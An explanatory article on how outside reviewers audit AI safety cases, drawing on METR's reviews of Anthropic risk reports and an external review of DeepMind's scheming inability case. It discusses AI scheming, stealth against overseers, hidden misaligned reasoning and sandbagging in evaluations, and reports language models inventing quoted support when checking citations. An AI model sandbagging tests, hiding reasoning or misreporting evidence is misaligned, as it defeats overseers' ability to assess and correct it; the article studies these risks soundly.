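# How external auditors check whether a safety case is supported by its cited evidence

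## What a safety case is and what an outside reviewer checks

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that run chemical plants or railway signalling systems write safety cases so that someone else, usually a regulator, can follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and object to any flaws. AI developers have recently begun to write similar documents about their most capable models. Google DeepMind published an explicit safety case for one of its models in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that serve the same purpose, even if they aren't laid out as safety cases, because they describe the models' risks and explain why the company judges them acceptable.

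An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence and reasoning in a safety case justify its conclusion. This support audit is narrower than an assessment of whether the system is safe, and the two can have different results.

### Claims, evidence and warrants

Suppose a village hall committee wants to rent out its upstairs room for a wedding dance with 120 guests. The committee claims that the floor will hold them. In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement that the argument needs. As evidence, the committee cites a surveyor's letter from 2019, which reports that 150 people sat through a concert in the room and that the surveyor measured no sag. The step from the letter to the claim relies on an unwritten premise that 120 dancers load a floor no more heavily than 150 seated listeners do. A premise that justifies the step from a piece of evidence to a claim is called a warrant.

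This warrant is doubtful. People who jump in time with music put much more force on a floor than their weight alone would, so the letter can be genuine and accurate without showing that the floor is safe. A careful neighbour who goes through the committee's papers might also check that the surveyor wrote 150, and ask whether damp has got into the joists since 2019. She can do most of this without inspecting the floor. She can then tell the committee whether it has shown that the floor is safe, but she won't know whether it actually is. The floor may be safe even if the committee hasn't shown it.

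In a real safety case, claims rest on layers of further claims before the argument reaches any evidence. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. It rests on four sub-claims, including one about experience with earlier models and another about Anthropic's own alignment assessment. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Many arguments leave that premise unstated, and a reviewer then has to identify it before anyone can discuss it.

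### How AI developers came to write them

Safety cases developed in industries where one failure can kill many people and no regulator can write a rule for every design. Nuclear operators were among the early users. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and British regulations of 1992 required this. Air traffic service providers write them when they change their equipment or procedures. In all these industries, the party that creates the risk is responsible for making the argument.

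In October 2024, Anthropic changed how it shows that a model is not dangerous, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Until then, it had specified in advance which evaluations would show that a model had become dangerous. The new process, which Anthropic said took safety case methods as an inspiration, required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the dangerous level. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

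Reports on specific risks came next. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the model's predecessor. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy to require Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. In each report, Anthropic must set out its threat models, evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

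Outside review matters partly because someone has to judge whether an argument is sound, whereas anyone can compare a test score with a pass mark. Anthropic concedes in the policy that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. It suggests that, in the short run, independent bodies such as auditors might review developers' arguments and hold them to a standard.

### Support audits and three other outside checks

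Newspapers tend to use "audit" for several kinds of work that outside organisations do on AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does more than one of these. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its own risk assessments, its reviews of developers' risk assessments and its model evaluations under separate headings.

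In a model evaluation, the evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks and reports what it can do. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 in partnership with Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025 without the company's involvement. The evaluator needs access to the model but not a safety case, and produces new evidence rather than checking whether the developer reasoned well from the evidence it already had.

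A compliance review compares what a company did with what it promised. In its scaling policy, Anthropic commits to commissioning one from a third party about once a year, limited to procedural commitments rather than substantive outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time, went to the board and covered every required topic even if its argument was poor, and could fault a late report whose argument was sound.

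An independent risk assessment is the most extensive kind of outside review. The assessor chooses the threat models, gathers the evidence and builds a separate case for safety or for danger. METR (2025) announced a programme of this kind in a November 2025 progress report. The programme would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, then combine the results into assessments of the industry.

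In the autumn of 2026, METR did both a support audit and an independent assessment of Anthropic. In the audit, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined what Anthropic had written. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The assessment did not depend on Anthropic having published a risk report, because METR used staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

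In practice, it is hard to keep the judgement of whether a claim is true separate from the judgement of whether the cited evidence supports it. METR did its review as part of the larger assessment and had access to the non-public data. An earlier review shows why separating the two judgements is still useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, had persuaded it. A reader who saw only the agreement would have taken it as an endorsement of Anthropic's argument.

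### The questions in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has put the reviewer's task in writing. Version 3.4 of its scaling policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it. In section 3.6 Anthropic asks outside reviewers to cover four topics:

- adequacy of information: whether the report contains enough to assess the risks it identifies;
- analytical rigour: how strong the reasoning and analysis are;
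- areas of disagreement: whether the reviewer disputes any key claim, and why;
- recommendations for reducing the risks further.

The reviewer's judgments of adequacy and rigour are the part of the review that checks whether the cited evidence supports the safety case. Disagreements and recommendations are separate, because a disagreement may rest on evidence the developer never mentioned and a recommendation concerns what to do next. Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge the general scope of its redactions, its reasons for them, the balance between its interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage is material to a disagreement. Materiality matters because, if crucial evidence is redacted, the public has only the reviewer's word that it supports the claim.

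METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was already organised around the same topics, including the four questions about redactions, so the policy's wording probably comes from that trial. Anthropic's pilot report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 could act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR divided the report into sixteen major claims: three overall conclusions, ten claims about particular routes to harm and three general claims about the model. It rated information and rigour separately for each claim. "Sufficient" meant no issues or only minor ones. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant issue that did not overturn the report's main conclusion, and "critical" meant an issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR used a separate column to record whether it agreed with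 each claim.

Under the information heading, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it worked out how complex a model's actions would have to be to poison the training data of later models. Under rigour, it found that Anthropic had claimed Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks but had been vague about which tasks it meant. METR's main disagreement was that the model might in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, since the strength of a statement that nobody found anything alarming depends on how thoroughly people looked.

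METR gave no claim a "critical" rating and agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its comments listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR's final comments listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. The review improved the report, but the published version covers the revised argument, so readers who want to know how well Anthropic reasoned without help need the earlier count.

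Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a Risk Report meets both of two conditions. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It would conclude this if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress had dramatically accelerated (roughly, to double its earlier rate) for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Second, the report must be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects part of the board) can each declare a report significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review at any time.

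The trigger is therefore narrow, and it depends on findings by people inside Anthropic's own governance. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model does not activate it. Neither does a fully public report on a very capable model, presumably because outsiders can then judge for themselves. Anthropic has sought outside review without waiting for the trigger. The 2025 pilot predates the rule, as does the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March, also under the heading of adequacy of information.

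Timing also limits what a review can do, because a critical review can arrive after the decision it concerns. The chief executive has normally approved the report before the board receives it. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and describes the practice as an experiment in a field with no well-established reviewers or procedures.

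### DeepMind's case and its outside review

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Phuong and colleagues make an unusually clear argument for a reviewer to check. They argue that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. AI safety researchers call such behaviour scheming, and an argument of this type a scheming inability case. Developers who make this case need to show only that the model is too weak to cause severe harm even if its aims are bad, which is much easier than proving that its aims are good.

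*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an argument with two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and it would need situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in. DeepMind supports this branch with published literature and its own threat modelling. In the second branch, DeepMind claims that its model falls short on stealth or on situational awareness. It supports this claim with evaluations on proxy tasks, which are small artificial exercises that stand in for the real thing.

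Write H for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has enough stealth" and A for "it has enough situational awareness". The outline is then:

- If H, then both S and A.
- Either not S or not A.
- Therefore not H.

The inference is valid, because a model that lacks one of two abilities required for a harm cannot do that harm. A reviewer must still check that "enough" means the same level in both premises, since a model that fails a demanding test of stealth may still have all the stealth the harm requires. The reviewer must also check the support for each premise. For the premise about requirements, the literature has to show that both abilities are necessary, and the threat modelling has to cover the realistic routes to harm. For the premise about the model, failure on the proxy tasks has to be a good sign of failure in a real deployment.

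Barrett and colleagues could not tell from DeepMind's public documents whether the company relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model or meant it as exploratory research. The example is therefore best read as an argument that a developer was willing to publish, and perhaps not as the basis for its decision.

The review team had six members from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. By contrast, in the 2025 pilot METR had unredacted drafts, written answers to its questions and a shared messaging channel with Anthropic's staff.

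Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for building and examining safety cases. It sets a demanding standard, under which confidence is adequate when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. After some background reading, each team member read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns, so that group discussion would not narrow what they looked for. The team then examined the scope of the case and its logic. Two members each took one branch of the case, listed the defeaters they found (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them) and criticised each other's lists.

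The team also did its own risk assessment, working out how a model inside Google might come to cause severe harm and developing four such pathways in detail. This helped the audit in two ways. A plausible pathway that needs neither stealth nor situational awareness would count against DeepMind's requirements branch, and the severity of the possible harm determines how much rigour a reviewer should demand. The team also weighed the evidence and challenged the theory behind the case. Finally, it built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, and refined the three most promising.

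With so little contact, the reviewers had to define some of the case's terms themselves. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so they adopted a definition from the literature: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

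## Whether the cited source says what the claim says

Suppose the village hall committee writes that its surveyor approved the floor for 150 people, and cites the surveyor's letter. The letter is real and the number is right, but the surveyor reported only that the floor hadn't sagged during a concert. The committee's sentence lacks fidelity, the agreement between what a cited source says and what the safety case reports it as saying.

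Fidelity is separate from the truth of the source. If the surveyor misread the gauge, the committee can report the letter accurately and still pass on a false measurement. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, make the same point about medical papers, where a correctly quoted fact is still unreliable if the study behind it is invalid. Fidelity is also separate from the weight of evidence. The committee may learn very little about dancers from an accurate account of a sound measurement taken with seated listeners. It makes sense to check fidelity first, because nobody can weigh a finding before knowing what it is.

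### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer can check whether a cited source says what the claim says in six steps. In an invented example, a risk report contains this sentence: "Independent testing confirmed that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided, and our monitoring would catch any attempt." A footnote at the end of the sentence cites an outside evaluator's report.

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true or false alone. This sentence has two, one about the model's abilities and one about the monitoring.
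2. Find the item cited for each claim, and the passage in it that is supposed to provide the support. The footnote comes after both claims, so the reviewer has to look for both.
3. Confirm that the item exists, and note its version and date. The evaluator's report is genuine, but it dates from March and covers a test version of the model. The company released the model in June, after further training.
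4. Restate the finding independently. The reviewer writes: "In 20 attempts of up to eight hours each, the March version completed none of three simulated attacks."
5. Compare the restatement with the claim on subject, quantity, conditions and degree of certainty. The evaluator tested a different version, on three attacks rather than all attacks, with a time limit. The evaluator observed failures, whereas the company wrote "cannot".
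6. Record a verdict, and copy out the passage that justifies it. For the claim about abilities, the source supports a weaker claim. For the claim about monitoring, the source does not address it, because the evaluator never tested the monitoring.

The other verdicts are that the source supports the claim as written and that it contradicts the claim. A contradiction is worse for the developer than a source that doesn't address the claim. If the evaluator's report doesn't mention monitoring, the claim about monitoring loses its support but may still be true. But if the evaluator had got an attack past the monitors, the developer's own evidence would count against the claim. *SemanticCite* (2025), which presents an automated citation checker, has only one "unsupported" category but adds an "uncertain" one, which a reviewer could use for items that are missing or not public.

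Auditors should write the restatement before rereading the developer's sentence, because a reader who has just seen a claim is inclined to find it in the source. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers doing external review in general first make their own assessment of matters such as risk pathways and evidence, so that the developer's view doesn't bias them.

Some citations aren't meant to support a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, worked with three legal analysts to sort the citations in American court opinions and lawyers' briefs by purpose. About 70% directly supported a statement of law. The rest gave a case's earlier history, background, comparisons or contrary authority. Safety case reviewers need to make the same distinction, because it would be unfair to fault a developer when a background reference doesn't prove the sentence it follows.

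### The sources in DeepMind's case

DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on the premise that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "expert consensus" and cited a 2022 report by Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues. Barrett's team compared both works with the premise.

Cotra describes a model that develops misaligned goals during training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training and deployment. The reviewers judged that her report supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness. It does not establish how much a model needs or how to measure it. Ngo and colleagues also treat situational awareness as a key enabler of deception, but they discuss alignment failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model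 scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind used the point about deception but left out the failures that don't require situational awareness.

DeepMind cited three more papers to show that researchers disagree about the level and type of situational awareness required. Two mainly measure situational awareness, and their results suggest that it increases with model size. Neither identifies a level that is necessary or sufficient for severe harm. The third, an earlier paper by Phuong and colleagues, comes closer because it connects a model's knowledge of itself with its ability to act on that knowledge, but it doesn't establish a threshold either. The reviewers concluded that the sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They also recorded a defeater against the label itself,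 because the evidence did not show that experts agree on the level.

The sources support only the general idea, but the argument depends on the specific threshold. DeepMind's tests of situational awareness look for the basic level, so a model that could cause severe harm with less awareness than that could fail every test and still be dangerous.

The evidence was weaker for DeepMind's claim that human employees under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett's team found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or empirical data. The closest thing was a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserted that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, which the reviewers called an intuitive analogy. DeepMind may have unpublished threat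 modelling, in which case the problem is partly a lack of access to company-held evidence, but readers of the public case have nothing to check the claim against.

The reviewers had a similar problem with some of the test results. DeepMind cited evaluations in support of the claim that its proxy tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, but didn't explain how the evaluations show this. Reviewers check fidelity by comparing a reported finding with the source, so if the developer only cites the source, they have to guess what the finding was supposed to be.

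DeepMind also stated its own conclusion inconsistently. According to the reviewers, the paper's abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, while the top claim in the argument diagram was that the model "could not" cause it. The diagram also omitted the text's restriction to harm through scheming. A reader who takes the diagram as a summary will therefore think DeepMind argued for a broader and more certain claim than it did. A reviewer following the procedure will catch this if they treat the body of the safety case as the source for its headline claim.

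### How often citations fail in medicine

Too few AI safety cases have been published to calculate a meaningful error rate, but medical researchers have been checking citations since the 1980s. They typically pick references from journal articles at random, read the cited sources, judge whether each one supports the statement it is attached to, and sort the failures into minor and major errors. In a 1985 study, De Lacey and colleagues found a minor error in an article that referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. They classed as major a claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, which cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome.

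Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 of these studies, covering 7,321 references. They estimated that 25.4% of references had errors and 11.9% had major ones. In their 2025 update, which covered 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, the estimates fell to 16.9% and 8.0%.

The drop reflects a change in how errors were counted, not more careful citation. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, so dividing errors by the number of references gives a higher rate than dividing by the number of quotations. The main analysis in 2015 used a mixed measure, mostly dividing by references. For the update, Baethge and Jergas divided by quotations, estimating their number where a study had counted only references. Recalculating the 28 older studies this way gave a total error rate of 17.0%, and they found no improvement over four decades. Mogull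 (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, also divided by quotations and got 14.5%, where the mixed measure would have given about 24%. A reviewer who reports 12 citation errors in a safety case should therefore say how many claims they checked and how they counted errors.

The error rates behind these averages differ widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculated that the major error rate in a new study could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. Journal prestige was a poor predictor of accuracy.

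Raters mostly agree about whether a citation is wrong. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.73 in the seven studies in the update that reported it. For minor errors, the one study in the 2015 review that calculated a separate kappa found only 0.26. Two careful reviewers of a safety case may therefore disagree about whether a small discrepancy is an error, so it's better to have two people rate the citations independently and to publish the disputed passages than to rely on a total error count.

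Quotation errors are often innocent. An author may misread a source, work under time pressure, or revise a sentence without updating its reference. Safety cases are revised in the same way, as Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was. Innocent errors can still matter. In an earlier study that Baethge and Jergas cite, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and only 5% were negligible.

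The medical rates may not apply to AI safety cases, because developers rely heavily on their own tests rather than on other people's papers. Auditors still need to check internal data in the same way. For example, an answer in Anthropic's staff survey was miscounted.

### How a chain of citations can create a fact

A claim can match its cited source and still have no evidence to support it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein also found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers on this belief, found 242, and mapped the 675 citations between them.

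One part of the belief was that the protein builds up before other abnormalities appear. An early paper had suggested only that certain deposits "may represent early changes". Later papers cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. Altogether, 27 papers made some version of the statement and supported it with 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that didn't discuss the order of events.

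A reviewer who checks only the last citation can miss a mistake made one step earlier. If a new paper cites one of the later papers for the claim that the deposits come first, the citation is faithful, because the later paper does say that. The same could happen if a developer cites last year's risk report for a finding that came from a small internal experiment. The reviewer has to trace the claim back to the document that contains the data and compare the two.

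Greenberg also found that some authors changed the meaning of data. In one study, researchers found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supporting citations.

Selective citation also made the belief look better supported than it was. Ten papers contained original data on whether the proteins were specifically present in patients' muscle. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to these papers, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Checking citations one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because an author can describe four favourable studies accurately and ignore six unfavourable ones. A reviewer has to search separately for evidence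 that the developer left out.

Of the documents Greenberg studied, grant applications are perhaps the closest to safety cases, since applicants also write to persuade a decision-maker. He requested 27 proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of the nine contained selective citation or invented facts of the kinds he had found in the papers. Some applicants used an invented fact to justify their proposed research.

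Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. He also had to interpret a lot of text, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. The problem also occurs in research on another disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but only two citations were to an article that questioned whether the operation worked.

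### What language models catch and miss

Tracing hundreds of citations by hand is slow, so reviewers will want language models to do some of the work. The easiest part to automate is confirming that a published source exists. This step is necessary because models often invent references when they help to write a document. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 references generated by language models, and an automated check rejected 50.3% as invalid. People reviewed 400 of the rejected references and found that eight had been wrongly rejected, including four that were sources other than papers. That error rate is small, but it could be higher for a safety case, which may cite many internal documents and web pages that no scholarly database contains.

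*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses a program that looks up each reference in two scholarly databases and scores the best match. The program labels a reference as existing if the score is at least 0.85, fabricated if it is below 0.60, and unresolved if it is in between. Its most common mistake was to label a fabricated reference as unresolved, so a person should check every unresolved reference. *CiteAudit* (2026) found a trade-off when it tested models on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, caught the largest share of the fabricated references but also rejected many genuine ones.

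It is much harder to check whether a real source supports a claim. Verma took correct citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and introduced errors into some of them. The easiest errors to spot were citations to an unrelated case, and the hardest were citations to the right case but the wrong page. He then gave models the legal passage and the text of the cited page or case, and asked whether the citation supported the statement.

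The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma concluded that the models were accepting pages on the right topic without checking whether they supported the specific statement. This would be a serious weakness in an AI safety audit, where the cited item may be a long technical report that discusses the right subject on nearly every page.

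The models also gave false reasons. In one test, GPT-5 accepted a cited page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as support for a rule about reading statements in context, and quoted a sentence that wasn't on the page. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly stated something it did not. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation could trust a bad citation more than they did before the check.

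Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. The models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more correct citations. GPT-4.1's detection rate on court opinions rose from 38% to 66%, while its false alarm rate rose from 11% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms, at about 5% with the new instructions, but it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason helped without raising false alarms, but it missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

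These figures need some caution, because changing a page number is an artificial error and some of the new pages may have supported the statement by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the expected answers for 84% to 88% of a small sample. Verma did not compare the models with human checkers on the same task, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, other research supports the same conclusion. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on citations from AI-written research reports, using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best score was 0.91 for judging whether a source was relevant, but 0.75 for judging whether it supported the facts, where the differences between models were within the margin of error. The benchmark's designers had deliberately made supported facts rare, which probably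 accounts for some of the gap between the two scores.

A check that covers only the quoted passage can also be too strict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical claims that models had backed with word-for-word quotes. The attached quotes fully supported only 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When another model searched the rest of the text that Claude had read, the figure rose to 85%. In many cases, then, Claude had read the supporting evidence but quoted too little of it. A reviewer should search the whole source before recording that it doesn't address a claim. If a language model does the searching, someone should confirm that the source contains the passage it reports, given how often GPT-5 invented support in Verma's tests.

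### Which steps still need a person

Suppose a safety case has 200 citations, and 16 of them, or 8%, cite a real document that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. If GPT-5.4 performed as it did on court opinions with extra reasoning, it would flag about 10 of the 16, along with about 24 of the 184 good citations. A reviewer who read only the 34 flagged items would accept the other 166 citations without checking them, and six of those would be bad. The real numbers would vary with the model and the documents, but if the whole argument depends on a claim, a model's failure to flag its citation isn't enough reason to accept it.

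Ordinary software can look up published references and search for quoted words, and language models can suggest which passages to read first. People should check how the text has been divided into claims. When Verma asked a model to change only the passage belonging to one citation, it often changed text belonging to others, which suggests that models have trouble telling which words a citation is meant to support. A person also needs to trace citation chains, at least when that means identifying a source nobody has supplied. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), models were better at judging a citation they were given than at recalling the right one. On the recall tasks, every model gave specific but mostly wrong answers at least 89% of the time.

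A person also needs to compare the source with the claim and decide whether the source supports it, particularly when the two differ in the conditions of a test or in a word such as "cannot". A reviewer should read the full cited passage for every claim that the conclusion depends on. For the other claims, a random sample may be enough, as long as the reviewer states its size and checks more claims if the sample contains major errors.

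## How strongly the evidence supports the claim

After establishing what a source found, the reviewer judges how strongly the finding supports the claim. In the village hall example, a floor strong enough for the dance would almost certainly not have sagged during the seated concert, but neither would most floors too weak for dancing. If 8 in 10 weak floors would have shown no sag, the surveyor's letter barely helps tell strong floors from weak ones.

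### The likelihood ratio

The weight of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians measure it with the likelihood ratio, where P stands for probability, C for the claim and E for the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)

Evidence supports the claim if its ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference if the ratio is exactly 1. The surveyor's letter has a ratio of about 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

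To update an opinion, a reader multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the careful neighbour thought, before she saw the letter, that the floor was 80% likely to be strong enough, because most village halls can support a dance. Her odds were 4 to 1, and the letter raised them to 4 × 1.25, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

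So the letter can have very little weight even if the committee quotes it accurately and the claim is 83% likely to be true. Nearly all of the neighbour's confidence came from what she already believed, and the letter changed it by only about three percentage points. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that an assessor may give an AI developer's claim a high probability because it seemed plausible from the start. They recommend looking at how much the evidence changes that probability.

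*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the framework used in the outside review of DeepMind's case, traces the idea to the codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. Good took the logarithm of the ratio so that the weights of independent items add up. The manifesto includes an example of evidence with no weight. Software testers use a program called an oracle to decide whether each test result is correct, and a developer might defend the oracle by pointing out that it worked well on an earlier version of the system. Without more information about the oracle and the system's requirements, that record is no more likely if the oracle is sound than if it isn't. Test results from an earlier AI model can have the same problem when a developer cites them to support a claim about a later model.

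### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network, and cites a test in which the model failed in all 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. That probability is 5% when p is about 5.8%. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound because any higher success rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing this result.

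A success rate just below the bound could still be serious, since attackers can usually try again. With a 5% success rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To get the upper bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 failed attacks in a row. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the same formula, that would take about three billion trials without a dangerous result.

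The likelihood ratio for the 50 failures depends on how often the model would succeed if the claim were false (not-C). If the claim is true, the model fails every time, so P(E given C) is 1. If the model instead succeeds 5% of the time, the probability of 50 failures is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and the ratio is about 13. At a 20% success rate the ratio is about 70,000, but at 1% it is only 1.7. The test is therefore excellent evidence against a high success rate but almost no evidence against a low one. A reviewer has to decide which success rates would matter for the harm in question before calling the evidence strong or weak.

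The ratio compares a hypothesis only with its negation. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) proposes instead dividing the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis by the sum of these probabilities across all the hypotheses. For success rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the 50 failures give weights of 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 and practically zero. The test therefore hardly distinguishes a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

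So far, the calculation assumes that a capable model would show its ability in the test, but it might not. The evaluators may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, or a faulty scoring program may have marked successes as failures. The model may also have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that a fault of this kind would make the model fail every attempt anyway. The probability of 50 failures is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.077), or about 0.26, and the ratio falls from 13 to 3.8. More trials would shrink the 0.077 towards zero but leave the 0.2 unchanged, so the ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5. A reader who began at even odds would be 79% confident in the claim after 50 trials, and more trials could never raise that above 83%.

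If the developer instead improved the test so that this chance fell to 10%, the same 50 trials would give a ratio of 5.9, which is higher than any number of trials of the original test could give. The developer could do this by giving the model better tools, or by showing that the test detects the ability in another model known to have it. A reviewer who sees a very large number of trials should therefore ask what the developer did to make sure that a capable model would pass.

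### How Barrett's team weighed DeepMind's tests

DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming depends on tests the model failed. Two members of the review team weighed these results by asking, for each claim, whether the results were more to be expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They divided the problem into three questions:

- Do the tasks reasonably represent the ability that DeepMind wanted to measure?
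- Do the results robustly show that the model performs badly on them?
- How far do the results show that the model would lack the ability in deployment?

They answered on a five-point scale: strong, moderate or weak support, mixed or neutral, and evidence against.

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Does the model perform badly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
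| Does it lack the ability in deployment? | Weak | Weak |

The results moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the broad claims about deployment, which DeepMind's conclusion depends on.

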